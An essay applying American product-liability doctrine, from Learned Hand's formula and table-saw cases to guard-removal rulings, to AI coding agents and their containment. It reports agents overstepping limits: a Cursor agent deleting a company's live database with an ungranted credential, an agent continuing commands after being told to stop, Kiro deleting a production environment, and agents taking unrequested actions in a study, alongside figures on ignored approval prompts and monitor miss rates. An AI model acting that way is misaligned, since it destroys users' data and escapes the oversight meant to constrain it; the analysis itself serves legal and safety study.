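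### Learned Hand's formula

The arithmetic behind the test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and the federal judge Learned Hand considered whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Under his formula, an owner who skips a precaution is careless if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

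For a guard, P is how much it lowers the probability of an accident, since few guards remove the risk entirely. Hamilton (2013), a federal appeals judge, describes a calculation of this kind from a lawsuit over a Ryobi table saw. John Graham, who had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, multiplied the average cost of a table-saw injury by the chance that a saw would injure someone during its life. He assumed that AIM, the system that stops the blade when it detects a hand, would prevent 90 percent of the harm, which gave a PL of $753 per saw. AIM would have added $50 to $150 to the price, so B was at most about a fifth of PL.

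People disagree about what to put into this simple formula. At the same 90 percent, CPSC later estimated a benefit of $3,153 and a cost of $338 to $1,210 for a bench saw. Comparing Graham's benefit with CPSC's costs would not show whether AIM was worth having, even after adjusting for inflation.

### From the formula to five factors

Judges seldom give a jury an equation. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court instead listed factors for a jury to weigh:

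- the gravity of the danger that the design poses
- the likelihood that the danger will lead to harm
- the mechanical feasibility of a safer alternative
- the financial cost of the improved design
- the adverse consequences of the alternative for the product and the consumer

Gravity corresponds to L and likelihood to P, while financial cost and adverse consequences make up B. Feasibility determines whether there was any precaution to put into the formula.

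*Barker* also shifted the burden of proof. Once injured people show that the design caused their injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's jury instructions work the same way, according to *Anderson v. Techtronic Industries North America, Inc*, another Ryobi case, decided in the Middle District of Florida. The burden matters most when nobody has good figures for P, as with agents, because whoever bears it loses if the evidence is missing.

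The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence judges, proposed a stricter test in 1998. Under section 2(b) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design, a safer one the maker could practically have used, and show that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe." Sharkey notes that courts have not widely adopted the alternative-design requirement, although most weigh risk against utility in some form. Florida's Supreme Court rejected it in 2015 because it placed an unfair burden on injured consumers. Florida juries may still consider whether a safer design was available, but a plaintiff can win without proving that one was.

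### What an ordinary user would expect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. The test involves no comparison of costs. It suited the manufacturing defects that were common in court cases in the 1960s, such as a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. Florida lets an injured person win under either test.

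The consumer-expectations test tends to help the maker of a saw, because everyone knows that a bare blade cuts. With an agent, the test may help the user, because few people would expect an agent doing a routine task in a test environment to delete a live database with a credential nobody gave it. But each well-publicized deletion makes the next one less surprising, which weakens the next victim's claim under this test. Under the risk-utility test, past accidents strengthen the claim because they are evidence of P, the probability of harm.

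### Osorio and the $179 saw

Carlos Osorio worked for a contractor who repaired and installed hardwood floors. The contractor had bought a Ryobi BTS15 bench saw at Home Depot for $179. On April 19, 2005, Osorio was cutting along the length of a board when his left hand slipped into the blade. He sued Ryobi for negligence and for breach of the implied warranty of merchantability, a seller's unwritten promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. In Massachusetts, that warranty takes the place of strict liability, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in the case, *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (Torruella, 2011).

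Osorio's main witness was Stephen Gass, the inventor of SawStop, who had shown AIM to Ryobi in 2000. Gass testified that it would add "less than $150" to the price of a saw. The jury also heard that workers could still carry a bench saw with AIM between job sites, but the two sides disagreed about whether such a light saw could absorb the shock of stopping the blade. When questioned by Ryobi's lawyer, Gass conceded that wet or pressure-treated wood could set off the brake.

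The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million but found him 35 percent at fault, after hearing that he had worked without the blade guard or the rip fence, which guides the wood. On the negligence claim alone, that finding would have cut the award to $975,000. He kept the full amount because the jury also found a breach of warranty, and his carelessness did not reduce damages on that claim.

Ryobi argued on appeal that Osorio had to present an alternative design that took account of the BTS15's weight, cost and other features. Torruella rejected this because Massachusetts law leaves the jury to balance the five factors, and extra cost or weight does not automatically defeat a claim. He cited an earlier case in which the state's highest court upheld a verdict against a snowmobile maker even though the plaintiff had suggested no alternative design. He also saw no need for a safer design to be on the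 market already, since a plaintiff may argue that the whole industry's standards are too low.

Ryobi argued more broadly that Osorio was condemning every cheap, light table saw. Lawyers call this categorical liability, which means making a company pay because a whole type of product is too dangerous, even though nobody can make a safer version. Courts have generally refused to impose it. Ryobi cited a case in which a court declined to hold a Volkswagen microbus to the crash standards of an ordinary car, because buyers had accepted less protection for cheap, roomy transport. In another, a court accepted a bullet-resistant vest that covered less of the body so that the wearer could move and stay cool.

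Torruella answered that categorical liability means liability without an alternative design, and Osorio had offered one. The trial court had heard hours of testimony on whether AIM would work in the BTS15 and what it would cost, and the jury had sided with Osorio.

This answers the legal objection but leaves the jury with the harder question of whether a saw that costs nearly twice as much and weighs more is a safer BTS15 or a different product for different buyers. Nicholas Wheeler, a lawyer writing in The Verdict (2014), compared the result to calling an $18,000 car defective because it lacked a $15,000 safety device. He acknowledged the reply that $150 is a small price for protecting fingers. Hand's formula supports that reply, because it compares the $150 with the injuries prevented, not with the price of the saw. The price matters under the fifth factor if the increase leaves some people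 without a saw they could have used safely.

### Stollings and a split among juries

On May 9, 2007, Brandon Stollings lost an index finger and parts of two others when a kickback sent his hand into the blade of a different Ryobi saw. He claimed the saw should have had AIM or a riving knife, the plate behind the blade that helps prevent kickback. A Chicago jury unanimously found for Ryobi in 2012, according to *Ryobi Wins Table Saw Safety Litigation* in Woodworker's Journal.

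The appeals court threw out that verdict in 2013. Ryobi's lawyer had spent more than half of his opening statement arguing that Gass and Stollings's lawyers were in a "joint venture" to sue saw makers until they licensed Gass's patents. He told the jury that one of those lawyers had filed over 90 such suits, with Gass as the expert in each. His evidence for the joint venture was a newspaper article, which was inadmissible for that purpose. Hamilton accepted that Ryobi could question Gass's motives as a witness, but the motives of Stollings's lawyers were irrelevant to whether the saw was defective.

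The appeals court also held that the trial judge should have let Graham testify about his $753 estimate. The judge had distrusted the 90 percent figure and thought that the cost of saw accidents to society was not relevant to Ryobi's particular design. According to Midpage's case summary, *Brandon Stollings v. Ryobi Technologies* (2013), the appeals court held that jurors could decide how far to trust the 90 percent figure and that the wider costs were relevant to the risk-utility test. The ruling allows a plaintiff to present a jury with something very close to Hand's formula, with numbers in it.

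Stollings won $1.25 million at the retrial in September 2014, according to his law firm, Heygood, Orr & Pearson (2014). Ryobi's former chief engineer told the jury that a riving knife would eliminate nearly all kickbacks. A riving knife is a cheap piece of metal or plastic, so the jurors could have found the saw defective for lacking one without deciding that AIM was worth its price.

Other juries sided with the makers. Johnson & Bell (2014), a defense firm, announced a win for Ryobi in Duluth, Minnesota, against a man who had asked for $6.4 million. MWL Law, another defense firm, reported a similar result for a Taiwanese manufacturer in North Carolina. The six verdicts divide evenly:

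| Trial | Year | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Osorio*, Massachusetts | 2010 | User, $1.5 million |
| *Stollings*, Illinois | 2012 | Maker (overturned in 2013) |
| *Stollings* retrial | 2014 | User, $1.25 million |
| Duluth, Minnesota | 2014 | Maker |
| *Anderson*, Florida | 2015 | User, $26,949 after a 75 percent reduction for his own fault |
| *Austin v. Rexon*, North Carolina | 2015 | Maker |

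The saws, the accidents and the state laws differed, so the juries did not necessarily contradict one another. But a manufacturer could not have learned from these verdicts whether it had to install AIM, because each jury decided only about the saw in its case.

*Anderson* shows what kind of evidence can persuade a jury. Ryobi's experts testified that AIM would have doubled the saw's weight and raised its price tenfold. But according to internal company documents, in 2001 AIM would have added less than $100 to the manufacturing cost and brought the retail price to $230. The Middle District of Florida also kept the jury from hearing that the saw met the industry's voluntary standard, because that standard did not address AIM.

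### The five factors applied to PocketOS

Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but no court is known to have ruled on the PocketOS deletion. Suppose PocketOS sued Anysphere under Massachusetts law, claiming that Cursor was defective because its containment was off by default.

PocketOS would first have to show that the guard was missing. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can stop destructive commands and a Plan Mode that limits the agent to reading until someone approves its plan. He doesn't say which of these were on by default or which settings PocketOS had changed. A court would need the settings Cursor shipped with and a record of any changes. If PocketOS had turned off a guard that would have stopped the deletion, it couldn't claim that Cursor had shipped without one.

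The gravity of the danger favors PocketOS, though less than it would if someone had lost a finger. One command deleted the live records of a business whose customers could not work without them. Anysphere could point out that Railway recovered the data. That would reduce the damages, but this factor concerns the harm a design could cause, and Cursor played no part in the recovery. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. A customer of a host without such backups might have lost everything.

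The evidence is weakest on the likelihood of harm. Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which an agent kept running commands after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING." A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode. These reports suggest that Anysphere knew of the danger, but they don't show how often it occurs. CPSC could estimate injuries per 10,000 saws. The equivalent here would be the number of unrequested destructive commands per million sessions, with and without containment, and Anysphere is the party most likely to have the logs.

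If containment cost each user $50 a year in lost time and the average deletion cost $20,000, containment would pay for itself if it prevented at least one deletion a year for every 400 users. A court would need only good evidence that the rate was above or below that level, not an exact figure.

Feasibility favors PocketOS in general, because sandboxes, network limits and approval prompts all exist. But PocketOS would also have to show that a particular guard would have prevented this particular deletion, and some might not have:

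- A sandbox that hid files outside the project would have helped only if the token was in one of those files.
- A network limit would have blocked the command only if Railway's address was off the permitted list, and an agent working on a test environment hosted by Railway might need that address.
- An approval prompt would have shown someone a command containing the word "volumeDelete," which a careful reader would probably have stopped.

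PocketOS could test this by running the same task many times with each guard on, since an agent can take different steps each time.

The financial cost also favors PocketOS, because a software guard costs very little per copy. Anysphere's internal estimates would be the best evidence of that cost, as Ryobi's were in *Anderson*.

Anysphere's best arguments concern the adverse consequences of guards, since containment can slow or block legitimate work. To support them, Anysphere would need to compare how many tasks users finish, and how quickly, with the guards on and off. The argument about categorical liability is weaker for agents than it was for saws. Ryobi could say that AIM would turn a cheap, light saw into a different product for every buyer, but Anysphere could not easily say the same about a sandbox that a developer can disable.

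If Cursor did ship without effective containment, PocketOS would have a reasonable case that the design was defective. Its main difficulties would be the default settings and proving that a guard would have worked. Foreseeability may be easier to establish. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may see unexpected behavior by an AI system as a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. *Operational Agency* goes further and proposes that courts treat an agent's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care.

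The case against Railway looks stronger on the same five factors. Its dashboard already had the alternative design, the 48-hour delay on deletions, and Abdelwahab had described how the delay worked, with simplified code, before the incident. Railway also had warning from *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum in which a customer asked for help recovering a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that the delay did not cover the API. Railway could answer that its API documentation warned of permanent deletion, and that automated scripts relied on deletions taking effect at once. The second answer is less convincing because Railway extended the delay to the API so quickly.

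### Whether an agent is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and the table saw in *Osorio* was plainly a product. The *Restatement (Third)* defines products as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption." It adds that other things, such as electricity, can count if people distribute and use them in a similar way, and software may qualify on that basis. The European Union has settled the question by statute, but American courts decide it case by case.

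Courts have long separated an object from the ideas it carries. Sharkey cites a mushroom guide whose readers relied on it and became severely ill. A federal appeals court held that the guide's contents were ideas and not a product. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them directly, like an instrument.

The most important decision on AI so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, which the Middle District of Florida issued on May 21, 2025. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her son, who had started using it at 14, died by suicide. The company argued that the app was a service. The court ruled that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions in it. She had complained that the app's design did not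 confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human mannerisms.

The court relied partly on an earlier Florida case about the ride-hailing company Lyft. A driver hit a pedestrian, who claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how it worked rather than any information it contained.

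This reasoning should apply more easily to an agent than to a chatbot. A chatbot does harm mainly through what it writes, so its maker can argue that the claim is really about ideas. An agent that deletes a database carries out an operation, and leaving out a sandbox is a design choice much like leaving out an age check.

*Garcia* is still a weak precedent. It is one trial court's order on a motion to dismiss, when the judge must accept the plaintiff's allegations as true. The National Law Review reports that the judge refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025. The case then settled before an appeals court could consider the ruling, according to scenarica's newsletter post *the warning label*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, nonetheless cites the order as confirmation that courts are extending design-based claims from social media to AI systems.

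The next important rulings may come from California. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve product liability cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The cases concern ChatGPT, so the rulings may settle whether a chatbot is a product but not address agents.

The answer could also vary with how a company sells its agent. Sharkey notes that the *Restatement (Third)* treats mass-marketed software as a good and custom software as a service. Cursor, which Anysphere sells in the same form to many customers, would probably count as a good. An agent that a consultant adapts to one law firm's documents would look more like a service. Railway continuously hosts its customers' data, so it could argue more easily than Anysphere that it provides a service, even though the design-defect case against Railway is stronger.

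A plaintiff who loses on this point can still sue for negligence, which covers services as well as products. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne suggests that negligence may be inadequate if agents remain a risk to third parties even when companies take reasonable care. This objection matters less for a missing guard, because a plaintiff can argue that reasonable care required one.

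Courts have said little about agents themselves. In the summer of 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that a person, not an agentic tool, is the one "accessing" a computer under the federal hacking law. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, adds that the hard part is working out which person. The ruling makes it harder for a company to treat its agent as the wrongdoer, but it doesn't decide whether an agent is a product or whether missing containment is a defect.

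### Losses that are only financial

Even if a court accepted that Cursor was a defective product, PocketOS might recover little. Under the economic-loss rule, people usually can't bring a tort claim for purely financial harm. The US Supreme Court adopted a version of the rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Turbines on several supertankers malfunctioned and damaged only themselves, and the companies that chartered the ships sued for repairs and lost income. The Court held that the manufacturer owed them nothing in tort, because commercial parties can divide such losses by contract. Most states have similar rules.

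The rule does not protect a maker whose product injures a person or damages property other than the product itself. Osorio could recover because the saw injured his hand. PocketOS would argue that Cursor destroyed other property, since the database belonged to PocketOS and was not part of Cursor. Anysphere would reply that data does not count as property under the rule.

Insurance cases give each side some support. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that computers suffered "physical damage" when a power failure wiped their programming. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision controls a tort claim. If a court treated the database as property, PocketOS could probably seek the cost of rebuilding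 it and some of the resulting lost income.

The car rental firms would have a weaker claim against Anysphere because they lost business through damage to somebody else's database. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it. The Supreme Court refused the charterer compensation from the dock because the propeller belonged to the shipowner. A court could treat the rental firms the same way and leave them to seek compensation under their contracts with PocketOS.

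PocketOS would likewise have to rely on its contracts with Anysphere and Railway. The implied warranty that preserved Osorio's full award might not help, because American sales law generally lets sellers disclaim it in business sales, and software companies often supply their products "as is."

The economic-loss rule makes sense for shipping companies whose lawyers negotiate each contract. It is harder to defend for a small firm that has to accept standard terms, and it weakens the incentive to build guards. Hand's formula counts the whole loss, but a maker compares the cost of a guard only with the damages it expects to pay. The invented hosting company could spend $500,000 a year on a deletion delay that prevented $1.8 million in losses. If the rule excluded three quarters of those losses, the delay would save only $450,000 in damages, and the company would have no financial reason to build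 it.

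## When users remove the guard or ignore the warning

A maker that builds a guard can still face a lawsuit after someone switches it off. If PocketOS had disabled a guard in Cursor, for example, it could still argue that Anysphere, Cursor's maker, should have expected customers to do so.

### What a maker has to expect

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), New York's highest court used a screwdriver to explain foreseeable misuse, which is a wrong use that a maker should expect and may have to design for. Screwdrivers aren't meant for prying the lids off cans, but the maker should know that people use them that way and make the shank strong enough.

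If a climber hung from a screwdriver wedged into a rock face and fell, the climber would bear the loss, because no maker would expect that use. If an owner ground the shank thinner and it snapped, the maker could argue that it never sold the tool that broke. Courts call this a substantial modification, and in New York it can free the maker from liability even if the maker foresaw it.

Someone who approves an agent's command without reading it, or gives the agent a token with far more access than the task requires, is misusing the agent in a way makers should expect by now. Someone who edits the agent's code to delete its permission check has modified the product. Turning the check off in the settings is harder to classify, because the maker provided that setting.

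### The hole in the safety gate

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks when a plastic molding machine caught his hand on October 15, 1971. Reed-Prentice had sold the machine in 1965 with a metal gate in front of the molds. The machine ran only while the gate was closed, so nobody could reach the molds as they came together. But Plastic Jewel wanted to mold beads onto a continuous nylon cord, and the finished string couldn't pass through the closed gate. The company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's Plexiglas window, and Robinson's hand somehow went through the hole.

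Reed-Prentice knew about the holes. Its representatives had seen two identical machines at the plant with the same opening, and the company had refused in writing to change the gate. An expert testified that two alterations to the $28,000 machine would have made the job safe: a pair of buttons that kept both hands busy, much like the guard missing in *Bexiga*, for $200, and a gate that moved vertically, for $400 to $500. A jury put 40 percent of the liability on Reed-Prentice and the rest on Plastic Jewel.

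The court threw out the verdict. Chief Judge Cooke wrote that the machine was safe when it left the maker, and that the maker's duty doesn't extend to "designing a product that is impossible to abuse." If a buyer destroys a key safety feature, he wrote, the maker isn't responsible for the resulting accident, "however foreseeable that modification may have been." Cooke acknowledged that workers' compensation law often prevents an injured worker from suing the employer, but he didn't think this justified making the maker pay.

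Judge Fuchsberg dissented. The machine couldn't make the customer's product unless somebody cut the hole, and this was the fourth one Reed-Prentice had sold to the same plant. He compared the sale to handing a loaded gun to a young boy. The dissent is more convincing on incentives, since Reed-Prentice could have prevented the accident for less than 2 percent of the machine's price. The majority's best answer is that a maker who had to track how every factory used its machines would never know when its duty ended.

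Later New York decisions narrowed the defense. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers Inc* (1985), an appeals court distinguished a forklift's removable guard from Robinson's gate, which Plastic Jewel had permanently ruined. In another decision, published by FindLaw, the court considered whether the maker had "purposefully designed" the machine to run without its guard. The New York courts also refused to dismiss a case about a baler to which the owner had added a service platform, because the maker had encouraged such platforms in its manual.

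The maker may also remain liable if the guard was badly made. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, the owner of a post hole digger removed a plastic shield that years of use had damaged beyond repair, and the exposed driveline later caught a woman and dragged her in. New York Appellate Digest's *A Third-Party's Removal of a Safety Device Did Not Require Summary Judgment* reports that the removal didn't automatically free the maker from liability because there was evidence that the shield was defective.

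An agent builder that offers a documented way to turn off approval prompts has designed its product to run without them, so it would have trouble using the *Robinson* defense. It would have a better argument under *Scarangella* if it could show that the user understood what the prompts did and chose to go without them.

### A warning that outlasts the guard

Hobart sold a commercial meat grinder with a safety guard, and a grocery store that later owned it took the guard off. The grinder had no warning about using it without the guard. Luis Liriano, a teenage employee, lost his hand and forearm in it. Hobart had learned after the sale that some buyers were removing the guards, and since 1962 it had put warnings on its new grinders.

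*Robinson* ruled out Liriano's claim that the design was defective. But in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp. (Liriano II)* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals decided that a maker can still have a duty to warn after someone has removed the guard. In the opinion, excerpted by vLex, the court found the reasons for limiting a maker's design duty "either not present or less cogent" when the claim concerns a warning. A warning label costs very little, but a guard that nobody can remove may be impossible to make.

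New York courts don't require warnings about dangers apparent to common sense, and most people know that a meat grinder can take off a hand. When the case returned to the federal appeals court in 1999, Guido Calabresi, by then a judge there, explained that a warning might still have helped, because a worker can learn from it that a guard exists and that nobody needs to use the machine without one. Casebriefs' *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* summarizes the rule as a duty to warn that can apply even when the danger is clear.

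According to Pfotenhauer, the jury in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* divided liability 95 percent to the employer and 5 percent to Hobart, the maker, and put a third of the total responsibility on Liriano, the injured worker. A duty to warn that carries so small a share of liability gives a maker a reason to print a label but not much reason to design a better guard.

For agents, Calabresi's point suggests that a warning beside the switch that turns off approval prompts should mention safer alternatives, such as the tool's sandbox. A user who reads only that a mode is dangerous may accept the danger to save time, without learning that the sandbox would save much of that time with less risk.

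### Why people take saw guards off

The Power Tool Institute analyzed 299 table-saw accidents from 2007 to 2015 and sent the results to CPSC. About 35 percent involved saws with modular guards, and more than half of those users had taken the guard off. CPSC's study of 2017 injuries found that most happened on saws with no guard attached. Injured owners of modular saws had removed the guard about as often as injured owners of older saws, so improving the guard had apparently not led people to leave it on.

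These figures cover only people who got hurt. If sawing without a guard is more dangerous, people who do it will be overrepresented in the figures, so the share of all owners who remove the guard could be well below half.

Users told CPSC that they removed guards to see the blade better or to make cuts that the guard prevents. CPSC wrote that working without every safety device in place "does not necessarily reflect neglect or ignorance." Someone who removes the guard to make such a cut is arguably not misusing the saw.

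CPSC ranks design changes above guards and guards above warnings, partly because users remove guards and ignore warnings. A design change that removes the hazard works without the user's cooperation, but a guard works only while it is attached. A warning leaves the hazard in place and works only if the user reads, believes and follows the warning every time, including when tired, stressed or pressured by others. CPSC expected few owners to bypass AIM, the blade-stopping system, because it doesn't interfere with ordinary cutting.

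By the same ranking, giving an agent a token that can't delete anything is a design change, and a sandbox is a guard. In practice, an approval prompt is more like a warning than a guard, because it prevents harm only if a person reads it, understands it and says no.

### Approving without reading

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93 percent. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do object when they have something worth reading.

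Anthropic also tested attention more directly in an experiment. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

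The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing a replacement for the prompts. Still, users would have to do far better than the testers did for the prompts to be a reliable guard.

People did much better in an independent study with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaches. They read plain-language descriptions and had nothing else to do, unlike a programmer who answers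 dozens of prompts while trying to finish something. Even so, about a third let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

Software workers' descriptions of their own habits fall between these results. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7 percent) said they read requests carefully, while 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents may have overstated their care, since few people like to call themselves careless. In the much smaller study *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

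More than three quarters of the practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they looked more carefully at requests to write, to delete or to gain higher privileges. But one interviewee said reading everything "kind of defeats the point of being faster," because a new request came every ten seconds.

Reading approval prompts more carefully would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py," a routine command for installing software. The prompt doesn't show what the script will do, and approving it lets whatever code is inside run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial agents show little more than a raw command on one line.

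It is foreseeable that a user will approve a harmful command under these conditions, although the maker will call it misuse. The company with the approval logs is best able to foresee it.

### Running with the prompts off

Many users turn off the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62 percent of users have tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the instructions an agent types at a command line.

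The habit seems to grow with experience. Another Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and that experienced users gave the agent more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The security company UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. One in five granted unrestricted permission to delete files, according to SecurityBrief. UpGuard sells security products, and people who publish their settings may be less cautious than others, but the result fits Anthropic's figures.

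The makers are open about the danger. The Claude Code option that turns off all prompts is called "dangerously-skip-permissions," and Anthropic describes it as unsafe in most situations. Users generally call running an agent this way "YOLO mode," after "you only live once." OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode with a milder name, Full Access.

A quarter of sessions start without the checks, even though the switch has the word "dangerously" in its name. This is what one would expect from CPSC's ranking. The name probably helps Anthropic in court more than it helps the user, because it is evidence that the user knew about the risk.

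Anthropic responded with a different guard, "auto mode", which it began making the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In this mode, a second AI model checks each risky action and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it missed 17 percent, and Anthropic warned that it was no substitute for careful human review of critical systems. But fatigue doesn't affect its checks, and users have less reason to turn it off.

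If courts applied *Robinson* by treating every disabled prompt as a destroyed safety gate, a maker would have little reason to design prompts that people leave on. It could keep shipping prompts that it knew people ignored or switched off, and blame the user after each accident. Courts would reward better design if they instead considered whether people could reasonably be expected to leave the guard on.

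### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, raised the question of what counts as user error. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* sets out both sides. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, which reported the outage in February 2026, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment," and a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was down for 13 hours in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China.

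Amazon said publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." An engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that Kiro asks for authorization by default before acting. The Financial Times reported that AWS had given the agent the same permissions as the engineer and that nobody required the usual approval from a second person.

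These accounts mostly agree that the permissions made the deletion possible and that the agent chose to delete the environment. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepts that a person could have made the same mistake but points out that the agent made this one. Calling the cause "not AI" leaves out the agent's choice. An ordinary script with the same permissions would have deleted the environment only if somebody had written that instruction.

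Neither side has disclosed whether Kiro asked before deleting. If it asked and an engineer approved, Amazon's case for user error is fairly strong. If the engineers had turned the prompts off, Amazon would have to explain why its own staff found the default unworkable. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable." The employee was also referring to a second incident, which involved another Amazon tool and which Amazon denies affected AWS.

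After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which shows that it could add a guard that didn't depend on one engineer getting the settings right. The change doesn't prove that Kiro was at fault, since a second reviewer could catch a badly configured permission as well as a bad decision by an agent.

Amazon was the maker, the deployer and the user, so it bore most of the cost whichever explanation was correct. Whether the incident counted as "user error" would have mattered much more to an outside customer. Giving an agent excessive permissions doesn't alter the agent, so the *Robinson* defense wouldn't apply. The maker would have to argue that the customer's mistake was unforeseeable, which would be difficult after Amazon's own engineers had made the same one.

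### Whether guards make people careless

Several woodworkers told the Consumer Product Safety Commission that active injury mitigation on table saws would give users a false sense of security. They said users would take more chances with the saw and carry the habit over to tools without that protection.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known version of this argument in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which examined seat belts and other equipment that the United States began requiring in cars in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without this equipment. Peltzman compared actual deaths with the number he would have expected from earlier trends and conditions, and found no reduction. He argued that drivers who felt safer drove less carefully, which economists call risk compensation. Some of his data suggested that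 fewer people in cars died but more pedestrians did.

Later research has been less favorable to the theory of risk compensation. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used data on how many people wore seat belts in each American state. They found that seat belts saved lives, though fewer than the government estimated, and found no significant evidence that wearing them made people drive more dangerously. Risk compensation probably occurs in some settings, but it doesn't usually cancel the benefit of a guard.

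CPSC admitted it couldn't predict whether saw users would take less care. It thought most would still fear the blade, because people dread a rare but horrible accident and don't want even a minor cut. It also argued that an effective system would make injuries less severe even if people became careless.

If AIM prevents 90 percent of the harm from each contact with the blade, users would have to touch the blade ten times as often to bring total harm back to its old level. If it prevents 70 percent, they would have to touch it more than three times as often. It seems unlikely that many woodworkers would become that careless, though the calculation doesn't cover accidents on other tools.

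A similar calculation works for agents. In Anthropic's experiment, human reviewers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. Users who switched to auto mode would have to face nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before they were worse off. They do seem to use some of the added safety to do more work, as Peltzman would expect. Anthropic says business customers using auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, which is far short of eight times as many.

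Yan's study contains a less comfortable result. One group of participants set their own rules before the simulated day began. For each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things, they chose whether the agent could act freely, had to ask or could never act. They mostly chose "ask," and when the agent did ask, they approved more of the actions that went beyond the task than people who had set no rules and had to approve everything:

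| Action nobody had requested | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people who had set rules, when asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |
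| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

The most cautious participants could have dropped out of the last column by choosing "never," which would raise the percentages. But this doesn't explain the whole difference. When every action that the rules blocked or allowed automatically is counted, 60 percent of the unrequested actions still went ahead, compared with 40 percent in the other group.

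Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already protected themselves. Yan doesn't test this explanation, and participants in both groups reported feeling about equally in control, which counts against it. Whatever the cause, most people who used the guard put off the choice it offered and were less strict when they made it later.

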